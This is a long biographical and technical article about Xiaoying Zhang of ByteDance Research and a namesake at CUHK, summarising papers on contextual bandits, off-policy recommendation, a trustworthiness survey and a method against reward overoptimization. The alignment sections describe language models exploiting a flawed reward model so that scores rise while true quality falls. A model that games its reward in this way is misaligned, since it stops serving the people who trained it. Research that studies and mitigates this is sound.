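# Xiaoying Zhang of ByteDance Research: career, publications and a namesake

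## Two researchers named Xiaoying Zhang and what their affiliations show

Xiaoying Zhang is a machine-learning researcher who has published on the alignment of large language models while at ByteDance Research, a research arm of the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (March 2024), Zhang, Jean-François Ton and colleagues proposed a way to estimate, with little computation, when the score used to train a model has become unreliable. Ton, who contributed equally with Zhang, and Yang Liu, the last author, are also at ByteDance Research.

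A second Xiaoying Zhang was working on language models in the same years, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) with Helen Meng, and interned at Tencent AI Lab. The two are easy to confuse because both appear to have a past at CUHK and each posted a paper on language models early in 2024. Accounts that give the ByteDance researcher a Tencent internship and a doctorate under Meng seem to have merged them. The evidence that they are two people comes from title pages and co-authors, and it is good, though some of it is weaker than it first looks.

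Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend. A standard tool for aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict how much people would like an answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, because it learns from a finite set of comparisons, and training can steer the language model towards answers that it scores too highly. Reward overoptimization, the problem in the ByteDance paper, occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

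The ByteDance researcher's earlier field was apparently contextual bandits. A contextual bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one option using known features and receives feedback only on that option. For example, a news app might recommend one article at a time and record only whether the reader clicked on it. The app has to use existing data about the reader while still trying articles whose appeal is uncertain. One common rule is to pick the option with the largest sum of estimated reward and confidence width, a bound on how far the estimate may lie from the truth. The width is large where similar data are scarce, so unfamiliar options get a bonus.

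The other Zhang's best-documented subject is hallucination, which means a fluent statement by a language model that is false.

### The affiliations in date order

*Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), presented at The Web Conference in April 2020, describes a recommender that occasionally asks its user a question. The title page lists Zhang in CUHK's computer science department, along with the last author, John C.S. Lui. The other two authors are Hong Xie, then at Chongqing University, and Hang Li, of ByteDance's AI Lab, so this Zhang was already writing with someone at ByteDance while at CUHK. According to *Prof. John C.S. Lui*, a biographical page from the University of Science and Technology of China, Lui heads a laboratory of students and postdoctoral researchers, and bandits are near the top of the listed research interests.

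By 2022 a Xiaoying Zhang at the same university was writing about chatbots. *Toward Self-learning End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents bots that keep learning after release and handle tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The title page lists only "The Chinese University of Hong Kong" for Zhang and Helen Meng, but both have contact addresses at the systems engineering department's domain. The other authors, Baolin Peng and Jianfeng Gao, were at Microsoft Research. The paper's system also includes a reward model, which evaluates the bot's replies and guides its reinforcement learning, so an interest in reward models does not distinguish the two Zhangs.

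The next paper in this line, *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, February 2024), describes a way to reduce hallucinations using a model's own checks on its answers. Zhang and Meng again list CUHK as their affiliation and have contact addresses in the systems engineering domain. Peng is again the second author, now at Tencent AI Lab in Bellevue, where Zhang did the work as an intern, according to a footnote. Because Meng, Peng and the department all recur, the same Zhang very likely co-wrote this paper and the one from 2022.

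The overoptimization paper followed in March 2024 and lists ByteDance Research as Zhang's only affiliation. Its title page also has an internship footnote, but that footnote refers to Wei Shen of Fudan University. Nothing marks Zhang as a student or a visitor.

*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) is a thesis written for CUHK's Department of Systems Engineering and Engineering Management. Its title page is marked "2025, Preprint" and leaves the name of the degree blank, so it does not establish that the university had awarded one. The thesis includes the chatbot work from 2022 and the factuality work from 2024, but has no chapter on bandits, recommender systems or reward overoptimization.

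### Whether one person could have held all these posts

These documents could describe a single career. Zhang would have started in computer science with Lui, moved across the university to work with Meng, spent some months at Tencent, taken a job at ByteDance and handed in the thesis late. None of these steps is strange by itself, since students do change supervisors and many people finish a thesis after starting work.

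The apparent clash in early 2024 does not rule this out either. Authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work, which may be many months before the paper appears. Someone could finish an internship in 2023, join ByteDance, and post a paper from each place within a few weeks of each other.

The long overlap between the two lines of work is much harder to explain. The *Xiaoying Zhang* page on dblp, a large online bibliography of computer science, lists papers from both lines in every year from 2021 to 2024. The table shows one paper from each line for each year.

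| Year | With Lui's group or ByteDance colleagues | With Helen Meng |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Heterogeneous Information Assisted Bandit Learning* | *Automatic Extraction of Semantic Patterns in Dialogs using Convex Polytopic Model* |
| 2022 | *Improving Bandit Learning Via Heterogeneous Information Networks* | *Toward Self-Learning End-to-End Task-oriented Dialog Systems* |
| 2023 | *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* | *SGP-TOD* |
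| 2024 | *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* | *Self-Alignment for Factuality* |

(The entry at the lower left is the overoptimization paper, which appeared under this new title at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.)

The papers in the left and right columns have no author in common except Zhang. Publication delays could explain about a year of overlap, particularly in 2021 and 2022, when work from a finished degree might still have been coming out. They do not explain new projects with both sets of colleagues in 2023 and 2024. A single author would have had to run two research programmes for years without any collaborator working on both, and then leave one programme out of the thesis. A thesis can omit side projects, but these would include papers at NeurIPS and The Web Conference.

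So there are far more likely two researchers than one, but this is an inference from the papers' co-authors, and dblp has not sorted the papers by researcher. Its page for the name opens with a notice that it is "just a disambiguation page" and that nobody has yet assigned the publications on it to an actual author. The page holds 157 records dated from 2006 to 2026, including a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, work on the infrared radiation of rocket plumes, and a method for detecting ice on wind-turbine blades. It gives no affiliations. The presence of the factuality paper and the overoptimization paper on the page shows only that each has an author with this name. Anyone who took the page for one researcher's publication list would end up with the merged biography.

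A paper's topic is also an unreliable guide to which Zhang wrote it. One of the page's two records for 2026, about adapting a language model to predict how radio signals weaken, is presumably by a third Xiaoying Zhang, because its co-authors include Jibo Wei, who has been publishing on wireless communication with someone of that name since 2007. Judging by the title alone, either of the other two might have written it.

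### The link to Lui's group

A NeurIPS 2023 paper suggests that the bandit researcher of 2020 is the Zhang who went to ByteDance. Apart from Zhang, the 2020 bandit paper and the 2024 overoptimization paper have no author in common. dblp lists the 2023 paper's authors as Zhang, Junpu Chen, Hongning Wang, Hong Xie, Yang Liu, Lui and Hang Li. Xie, Lui and Li were Zhang's co-authors in 2020, and Wang and Liu were Zhang's co-authors in 2024. If two different Zhangs wrote the 2020 and 2024 papers, one of them must have started working with the other's collaborators by 2023, which would be quite a coincidence.

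A preprint from March 2023 with a very similar title, *Uncertainty-Aware Off-Policy Learning*, has the same authors except for Lui and Liu. Another paper from that year, on making recommendations more varied, is by Zhang, Wang and Li alone. Yang Liu is a very common name and would prove little by itself, but the combination with Hongning Wang in both 2023 and 2024 makes the match convincing.

Similar mathematics in the overoptimization paper and the 2020 bandit paper also supports the link between them. Zhang and colleagues took the uncertainty estimate in the overoptimization paper from research on neural bandits, where a neural network supplies the features. It is a confidence width of the same general kind as the one Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 to choose which article to recommend. A wide interval is a reason to try an option in the bandit paper, but a reason to distrust a high score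 in the overoptimization paper. Many researchers know this technique, so the resemblance is not enough to establish the link on its own.

Zhang's position in Lui's department is less certain. The 2020 title page gives a department but no job title. Zhang and Lui published joint papers from 2017 to 2023, about what one would expect of a doctoral student who kept publishing with a former supervisor, though a research assistant would also fit. A few web searches found no CV, thesis record or student list that confirms a doctorate or gives its year, but a more thorough search might find one. For now, the evidence supports only the description "apparently a former student of CUHK's computer science department".

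### The ByteDance Seed papers

The name also appears on two more recent works from ByteDance Seed, the company's group for large AI models. One is the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* of May 2025, about a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. dblp lists a Xiaoying Zhang among the report's many authors.

The other is a paper at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check visual material, such as images generated by another model, and explain what is wrong with it. They also wrote a test of this skill with 3,594 true-or-false questions. People scored 0.932, compared with 0.745 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, and 0.731 for Seed1.5-VL. Xinchen Zhang is the first author. Xiaoying Zhang is the second and lists ByteDance Seed as the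 only affiliation.

The same Xiaoying Zhang probably worked on both papers, since Youbin Wu and Guang Shi also co-wrote both. It is unclear which Xiaoying Zhang this is.

The obvious candidate is the researcher who was already at ByteDance, since moving from ByteDance Research to Seed would be a transfer within one company. The subjects are also similar, because a verifier scores another model's output much as a reward model does.

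But Zhang of CUHK systems engineering had been moving towards the same subject. In March 2025 a Xiaoying Zhang posted *Will Pre-Training Ever End?*, about multimodal models that improve themselves, with Helen Meng among the co-authors. *Critique-GRPO*, on using written criticism to train a model's reasoning, followed in June, again with Meng. Zhang and colleagues open the verifier paper with an argument close to both of these papers, that critique will be a key driver of progress in multimodal reasoning. The CUHK Zhang's thesis also became public in August 2025, and people finishing a thesis tend to be looking for jobs. This Zhang had already done one internship in industry and could well have gone to ByteDance for another, or for a first post.

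Co-authors help identify the Xiaoying Zhang on the earlier papers, but not the one on the verifier paper. None of its eight other authors worked on the overoptimization paper, the factuality paper or the multimodal paper of March 2025. The name is common, so the author at Seed might be someone else.

A shared employer is perhaps slightly better evidence than a similar topic, but it is too weak to support a biography. The latest papers whose co-authors firmly link them to Zhang of ByteDance Research date from 2024, and that Zhang's current workplace is unknown. A personal page or an employment history on OpenReview, the site that handles peer review for ICLR, could settle the matter if it listed the Seed papers with either the bandit work or the thesis.

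## Doctoral research on bandits and early recommender work at ByteDance

Two of Zhang's early papers at CUHK deal with misleading data from online platforms. In *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems* (2018), Zhang, Xie and colleagues analysed 42 million ratings from Amazon and TripAdvisor. They found that new ratings drift towards a product's earlier ratings when these are close to its real quality, and away from them when they are far off. In *Sybil Detection in Social-Activity Networks* (2018), Zhang, Xie and Lui looked for fake accounts by tracking whom honest users reply to and mention, because people are choosier about this than about accepting friend requests.

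The bandit work began with a different problem, that of learning someone's taste without showing them many things they dislike.

### The confidence width and slow learning

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues set out to improve LinUCB, the standard algorithm, which uses a linear model. A list of numbers x describes each article, and another list θ describes the reader's taste. The expected reward, such as the chance of a click, is xᵀθ, the sum of the products of matching entries. LinUCB estimates θ from past clicks and picks the article with the highest sum of estimated reward and confidence width.

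The width follows from ordinary least squares. Suppose the reader has seen articles x₁ to xₙ, and each reward was xᵢᵀθ plus random noise εᵢ. Let M be the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The estimate is θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ xᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward for article i. Substituting xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ for rᵢ gives the error:

θ̂ − θ = M⁻¹ Σ xᵢεᵢ

For a new article with features e, the error in the predicted reward is therefore Σ (eᵀM⁻¹xᵢ)εᵢ. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of this error is

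σ² Σ (eᵀM⁻¹xᵢ)² = σ² eᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹e = σ² eᵀM⁻¹e

So the typical error is σ times √(eᵀM⁻¹e), and this square root is the confidence width, up to a constant. (In practice, algorithms add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M so that they can invert it from the start.)

Independence is a doubtful assumption in a bandit problem, because the noise in one round affects which article comes next. Zhang and colleagues derive the same expression without assuming independence. They use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to split the error into the width and a noise term, then bound the noise term with a 2011 theorem by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári.

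For example, suppose a news app describes articles by two features, sport and cooking. It has shown a reader 100 sports articles, each with features (1,0), and one cooking article, with features (0,1). M is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and M⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The width is √0.01 = 0.1 for another sports article and √1 = 1 for another cooking article.

If the estimated chance of a click is 0.5 for sport and 0.3 for cooking, and the algorithm adds one width to each, sport scores 0.6 and cooking scores 1.3, so the app shows cooking. If the estimates didn't change, it would show eleven cooking articles in a row before going back to sport. This is why ordinary bandits learn slowly, and a real system has many more than two features to explore.

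### How ConUCB asks questions

*Conversational Contextual Bandit* introduced ConUCB, an algorithm that learns faster by occasionally asking the reader about a key-term, which is a category, topic or keyword that applies to many articles, such as "basketball". An article about an NBA game and one about basketball shoes may have very different features, so LinUCB learns little about a reader's interest in one from a click on the other. ConUCB can use a single answer about basketball for both articles.

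A table of weights records how strongly each article relates to each key-term. ConUCB assumes that a reader's expected answer about a key-term is the weighted average of their expected rewards for the related articles. It can therefore treat the key-term as an article whose features are the weighted average of the related articles' features.

The answers then feed into the estimate of the reader's taste in two steps. ConUCB first fits a preliminary taste vector θ̃ to the answers alone. It then chooses the final estimate θ̂ to minimise

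λ × (sum of squared errors on past clicks) + (1 − λ) × (squared distance from θ̂ to θ̃)

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Early on there are few clicks, so the second term keeps the estimate close to what the reader said. The first term grows with every click and eventually dominates.

ConUCB asks about the key-term that should most improve its predictions for the articles on offer in that round. It can work this out before hearing the answer, because the width depends only on features and not on rewards. Let X hold the features of the articles on offer, x̃ those of a key-term, and M̃ the matrix built from past questions, just as M is built from past clicks. ConUCB picks the key-term with the largest value of

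‖X M⁻¹M̃⁻¹x̃‖² / (1 + x̃ᵀM̃⁻¹x̃)

This is how much one more question about the key-term would reduce the total uncertainty about the current articles that comes from θ̃. Repeating a question earns less each time, and a topic unrelated to anything on offer earns little. (Strictly, the rule minimises an upper bound on the expected error, which is easier to calculate than the error itself.)

After any questions, ConUCB chooses an article much as LinUCB does. Its confidence width has one part for noise in the clicks and another for uncertainty in the answers.

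### The regret bound

Regret is the expected reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best article has a 30% chance of a click and the algorithm shows one with a 10% chance, that round adds 0.2 to the regret. R(T) is the total regret over T rounds.

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on ConUCB's regret that holds with high probability. With d features, and leaving out constants, it compares with LinUCB's as follows:

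- LinUCB: √(dT log T) × √(d log T)
- ConUCB: √(dT log T) × [(1 − √λ)√(d + log T) + √λ √(d log T)]

The gain comes from replacing the product d log T with the sum d + log T in part of the expression. For 50 features and 1,000 rounds, √(d log T) is about 18.6 and √(d + log T) is about 7.5. With λ at 0.5, the highest value the theorem covers, the expression in brackets is 15.4, 17% below LinUCB's 18.6. With λ at 0.1, it is 11.0, or 41% below. But the full bound has another term that grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the algorithm cannot ignore the clicks altogether.

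This supports asking questions less than it seems to, because a lower upper bound on regret does not guarantee lower regret. The number of questions appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, and asking more makes the bound slightly larger. The proof also assumes that the tastes people express in their answers roughly match those that drive their clicks. The evidence that questions speed up learning therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

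### Tests on synthetic, Yelp and Toutiao data

Zhang and colleagues compared ConUCB with LinUCB, a method based on questions about single items, and variants of ConUCB with different rules for choosing key-terms. They plotted the results as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

The synthetic test had 200 simulated users, 5,000 items and 500 key-terms, with 50 items available in each round. Averaged over ten runs, ConUCB had the lowest regret and LinUCB the highest. Asking users about items reduced regret, but asking about key-terms reduced it much more, even when the algorithm chose the key-terms at random.

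The timing of the questions also affected regret. Under one schedule, the system asked five questions at a time at increasingly long intervals, or about 30 questions by round 1,000 if the schedule's formula uses the natural logarithm. Under another, it asked five questions every 50 rounds, or 100 in total, and regret was much higher, probably because early answers improve all later choices.

For the Yelp test, Zhang and colleagues used 342,237 reviews of 25,160 restaurants by 1,998 users, with 1,004 restaurant categories as key-terms. ConUCB again had the lowest regret. The test was still largely a simulation, because the researchers estimated each user's taste from the reviews and then generated the rewards and answers from the linear model that the algorithm assumes.

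The test on Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, used real clicks. The data covered 2,000 users in December 2017, with about 1.7 million articles, 8.5 million interactions and 2,957 key-terms. According to a footnote, Zhang did the work as an intern at ByteDance's AI Lab, where Hang Li was based. This adds to the evidence that the bandit researcher is the one who later joined ByteDance.

In each round the algorithms chose among the article Toutiao had served and 49 others the user had interacted with. This kind of test counts only the rounds where an algorithm picks the served article. ConUCB had the highest click rate. Asking about items barely improved on LinUCB, and two of the more elaborate rules for choosing key-terms did worse than random choice because they kept choosing very broad ones.

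Zhang and colleagues calculated the Toutiao users' answers instead of asking them questions. They inferred each user's taste from their reading in November 2017 and derived the answers from it, using the same weighted average that ConUCB assumes. Real people might skip a question, misunderstand it, or claim more interest in serious news than their reading shows. The questions might also annoy them enough to close the app. A log also can't show how someone would have reacted to an article they never saw, or how their taste might change after weeks of different recommendations. Measuring these effects would require a test on live users, which the paper does not include.

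Later researchers also changed the algorithm. *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits* (2023) replaces the two-step estimate with a single one that pools clicks and answers, on the grounds that this makes better use of the feedback.

### Recommending a wider range of items

*Disentangled Representation for Diversified Recommendations* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2023) includes a live test. The paper was written at ByteDance's AI Lab and presented at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Recommenders tend to show people too many items from their favourite category. The paper's method treats the chance that someone likes an item as the chance that they like its category multiplied by the chance that they like its other qualities. A good romance film can then compete with an average action film, even for someone who mostly watches action.

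The method was more accurate than its base model and gave more varied recommendations on two sets of film ratings and one of book reviews. In a 17-day test on Toutiao, it replaced the main system that proposes articles. The click rate rose by about 1%, and the number of categories people read rose by 2.4%, although the number of categories they were shown rose by only 0.2%.

### Learning from another system's records

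In *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues returned to the confidence width. Off-policy learning means training a new recommender on records of how people reacted to the old one. Companies usually have such records, but the old system decided what people saw.

The usual correction multiplies each recorded reward by the new system's probability of showing the item, divided by the old system's. If the old system showed a song 1% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each recorded reward for that song counts ten times.

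Often nobody recorded the old probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. Errors do the most harm when the probability is small. If the estimate for the song is 0.1% instead of 1%, each reaction counts 100 times. Small estimates also tend to be the least reliable, because they belong to items that rarely appear in the records.

Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply each record by a further weight, φ. They bound the mean squared error in the estimated value of the new system, consider every true probability within the confidence interval, and choose the φ that makes the worst case as small as possible. Let r be the ratio of the new probability to the estimated old one, and U the confidence width. Setting one scaling constant to 1 and leaving out a cap, the solution is

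φ = c / (c e^(−γU) + r² e^(γU))

where c balances bias against variance and γ sets how cautious the interval is.

Suppose c = 100 and two records have ratios of 2 and 50. Without uncertainty, their weights are 0.96 and 0.038, and each record counts about 1.9 times. If γU is 0.5, the first counts 3.0 times and the second 1.2 times. Uncertainty therefore increases the influence of a record with a small ratio, which may be a rare success that the usual correction undercounts. It reduces the influence of a record with a large ratio, which may be large only because of a bad estimate.

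A neural network estimates the old probabilities. U has the same form as the width in the linear model, but uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters of its last layer instead of an article's features. If that layer is linear, the gradient equals the features it receives. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same idea to reward models.

In a synthetic test with known probabilities, when the old system was highly predictable, the usual correction had a mean squared error of 15.8 with estimated probabilities and 0.088 with the true ones. The second error was still higher than the new weighting's 0.021 because large ratios make the result noisy even when they are correct. When the old system spread its choices more evenly, the usual correction with the true probabilities had a lower error than the new weighting, at 0.0020 against 0.0043.

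The researchers also trained recommenders on three real datasets and tested them on items that users had received at random. The table gives precision, the share of top recommendations that users liked.

| Dataset | Usual correction, with large ratios capped | Best other method in the main comparison | New weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 (music, top 5) | 0.281 | 0.284 | 0.287 |
| Coat (clothing, top 5) | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.288 |
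| KuaiRec (short videos, top 50) | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.912 |

The gains over the next-best method are small but statistically significant. In another test on Coat, methods that also predict the missing reactions did about as well as the new weighting. The researchers tuned their settings on a small part of the randomised data, which a company with only ordinary records would not have.

Simpler ways of using the uncertainty did much worse than the usual correction, which had a precision of 0.281 on the music data. Reducing the weight of every uncertain record gave 0.183, and increasing it gave 0.195.

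## Alignment experiments at ByteDance Research

By August 2023 Zhang was working on language models at ByteDance Research and had co-written, with eight others, a long survey on how to test them. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao et al., 2023) divides the subject into seven categories and 29 sub-categories. Yang Liu and Yuanshun Yao led the work, Ton is the third author and Zhang the fourth. Nothing in the survey shows which of its positions were Zhang's.

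The author list also links the bandit work to the alignment work, since it includes Hang Li as well as Liu and Ton.

### What the survey measured

| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration (misplaced confidence), sycophancy |
| Safety | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
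| Fairness | Injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, disparate performance |
| Resistance to misuse | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted content |
| Explainability and reasoning | Lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
| Social norms | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | Prompt attacks, distribution shifts, feedback loops between a model and its users, poisoned training data |

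Liu and colleagues chose these categories by reading earlier research and considering how many uses of language models each problem would damage. They do not claim that the list is complete. They mainly argue that each problem needs its own alignment tests, and often its own training data. For example, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour has many entries on violence but few on child abuse or self-harm. A model trained on it may learn much less about the rarer subjects.

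They tested eight sub-categories on six models, from the original GPT-3, which had no alignment training, to GPT-4. To save human labour, they had language models write many of the questions and GPT-4 mark many of the answers, with some checks by people. More heavily aligned models generally did better, but the results varied a great deal by subject:

- ChatGPT and GPT-4 refused nearly all of 984 unsafe questions.
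- On 361 questions about gender stereotypes, even GPT-4 declined to choose a stereotype less than 60% of the time.
- Given passages from a Harry Potter book, GPT-4 continued 18% of them almost word for word, close to the original GPT-3's rate of nearly 20%.
- Typing errors in a question made all six models less consistent.

In most of the misuse tests, the original GPT-3 did better than a later version with some alignment training. GPT-3 mostly produced nonsense, which GPT-4 marked as a failure to carry out the harmful request. Liu and colleagues concluded that teaching a model to follow instructions without also making it trustworthy could do more harm than not aligning it at all.

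They also used the safety tests, with GPT-4's verdicts as labels, to train GPT-2, a much older model. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on good examples, GPT-4 preferred its new answers for 71% of the test prompts and its original ones for 13%. Reinforcement learning with a reward model added little. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers for 38% of prompts and the fine-tuned model's for 32%, a small difference on 100 prompts. Since GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, even the gain from fine-tuning may partly reflect GPT-4's own preferences.

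The open problems Liu and colleagues list include whether RLHF is the best way to align a language model and how much labellers' personal views affect the result. They presented the survey at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary page, *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), lists the survey as the 30th framework in its database of AI risks.

### A confidence width for reward models

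*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, addresses the narrower problem of how to tell when a reward model's score is unreliable. The version presented at NeurIPS 2024 dropped the name of the method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), from the title of the March preprint and added experiments, including a comparison with a larger set of reward models. Liu's affiliation changed from ByteDance Research to the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hongning Wang was at Tsinghua University. The paper credits Zhang and Ton equally and notes Shen's internship, but does not otherwise specify who did what.

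A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer. The language model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers e, called an embedding. The extra layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If φ is the list of weights, the reward is

r = φᵀe

Training adjusts the model to give a higher reward to the answer people preferred in each pair. The difference between the two rewards determines the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-reward answer. A difference of 1, for instance, means a 73% chance.

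Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding is fairly dependable because it draws on what the language model learned from a vast amount of text. The weights depend entirely on the preference data, so they are more likely to be wrong for unfamiliar answers.

This is the same linear model as in the bandit work, with the embedding in place of an article's features, and the confidence width has the same form:

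U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

M is built as before, but from the embeddings of all the answers in the preference data, and b sets how cautious the estimate is.

The usual alternative is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. All of them must then score every answer during training, which takes memory and time. The confidence width needs only one reward model. M⁻¹ can be calculated in advance, and each answer then takes about d² multiplications, where d is the length of the embedding. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096, so this is about 17 million multiplications, compared with the billions that the reward model itself needs for every word.

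Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated reward differs from the true one by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix, which describes how training on one example affects the output for another, is positive definite. Under these assumptions, the true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a bounded remainder, which accounts for the constant.

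Real networks are finite, though Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that made similar assumptions about language models and got useful results. The theorem also gives no value for the constant, so U does not give the size of the error on any one answer. Zhang and colleagues use U only to compare answers, and they choose b by experiment.

Moving from bandits to preference data raises another difficulty, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, not the reward of either. Suppose both answers in every training pair had the same length. The data couldn't show whether people like longer answers, yet those lengths would count as familiar under M. So the theorem seems to need pairs that differ in every relevant way, and U may be too small where they don't.

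### Training against the worst plausible reward

If φ̂ is the estimated list of weights, the true weights probably lie in the region where

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

AdvPO trains the language model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights in this region. In other words, it looks for the model that maximises

min over φ of [average φᵀe of the model's answers − average φᵀe of reference answers] − β × KL

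KL measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly to discourage this. The reference answers can be any acceptable answers to the same questions, such as the ones people preferred in the data. They make the method less cautious, because uncertainty about features they share with the model's answers cancels out.

The inner minimum has an exact solution, so the training does not have to search for the worst weights. Let g be the average embedding of the model's answers minus that of the reference answers. The expression in square brackets is gᵀφ, and its lowest value in the region is

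gᵀφ̂ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The first term is the model's estimated advantage over the references, and the second is the confidence width of that advantage. During training, this amounts to subtracting b eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the score of each answer. The subtraction lowers an answer's score if the answer resembles the model's overall drift from the references, especially where data are scarce, and raises it if the answer goes against that drift.

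Earlier methods instead penalise each answer for its own uncertainty. Suppose M is the identity matrix, b is 1, there are no reference answers, and a language model gives two answers equally often, with embeddings (0,1) and (0,−1). Each has a width of 1, so the earlier methods subtract 1 from both scores. The average embedding is (0,0), so AdvPO subtracts nothing from the average reward. Any error in the second weight raises one answer's score by as much as it lowers the other's, so the errors cancel in the average. If the model gave only the first answer, they would not cancel, and AdvPO's penalty would be 1.

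Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each answer, using the fact that the width of an average is never larger than the average of the widths. They say AdvPO is therefore more effective. That doesn't follow from the proof, since a penalty can also be too small, so the claim depends on the experiments.

### Tests on dialogues and summaries

Zhang and colleagues used two public datasets of human preferences. Anthropic HH has 170,000 dialogues with an AI assistant, and TL;DR has summaries of Reddit posts. The language models and reward models were mostly versions of Llama with 7 billion parameters.

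Nobody can observe the true reward of an answer directly, so the first experiment simulated human judgement with a larger reward model of 13 billion parameters. This model labelled the data for training the smaller reward model, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They also set β to zero, which removes the usual safeguard against overoptimization.

With PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the smaller model's score kept rising while the larger model's score began to fall. With AdvPO, the larger model's score stayed high and the language model drifted less from its starting point. The experiment set β to zero, which ordinary RLHF does not do, so the result shows that AdvPO can prevent severe overoptimization, but not how much it helps in normal use.

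The table shows how closely each uncertainty measure followed the gap between the two scores during PPO training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure of uncertainty | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence width, one 7B reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Using five 3-billion-parameter models instead of three did not solve the problem on TL;DR. The confidence width clearly worked well as a warning that training had gone too far. But the width and the gap both grow during training, which alone can produce a high correlation, so these figures don't show that the width can identify individual answers with inflated scores.

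For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on the real human preferences and set β to 0.05. They compared answers to 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because it tended to favour answers based on their position. If the verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

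| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Confidence width, penalising each answer | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Ensemble of three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
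| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

(LoRA saves memory by training a small set of extra weights for each reward model instead of a full copy.)

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. PPO trailed AdvPO by 57 percentage points on summaries, but by only 16 when it also used reference answers. AdvPO without reference answers also trailed the full version by 57 points, while the method that penalised each answer trailed by 37. So on summaries, the less pessimistic objective by itself may have been no better than PPO and worse than the older per-answer penalty. On dialogues it looked better than both. No experiment compared these three methods directly.

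The comparison with PPO plus reference answers best indicates what the uncertainty estimate adds. AdvPO won 71 to 50 on dialogues and 55 to 39 on summaries. Either margin could be due to chance, but it is less likely that both are.

How the researchers chose the final models may also have helped AdvPO. They picked the PPO model with the highest score on a separate set of prompts. For AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising, a check that could have improved the choice of PPO model too.

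The saving in computation is easier to establish, because AdvPO beat the ensemble of three 7B reward models while using only one. The experiments ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips. In the simulation, training a reward model took about a day and running PPO took two. The results apply to small models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues left two things to future work: testing models with around 70 billion parameters, and using the width to choose which answers people should label next.

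### Three other alignment papers from 2024

Zhang also co-wrote three papers that year with Liu and Yao, the leaders of the survey. The closest to AdvPO is *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, with Wei Shen as first author and Zhang as second. Before reinforcement learning starts, the method collects baseline answers to each prompt and scores them. It then rewards the language model for how far its answers score above the baseline, so the model gains little from prompts on which the reward model scores every answer highly. The method did better than standard PPO in evaluations by people and GPT models.

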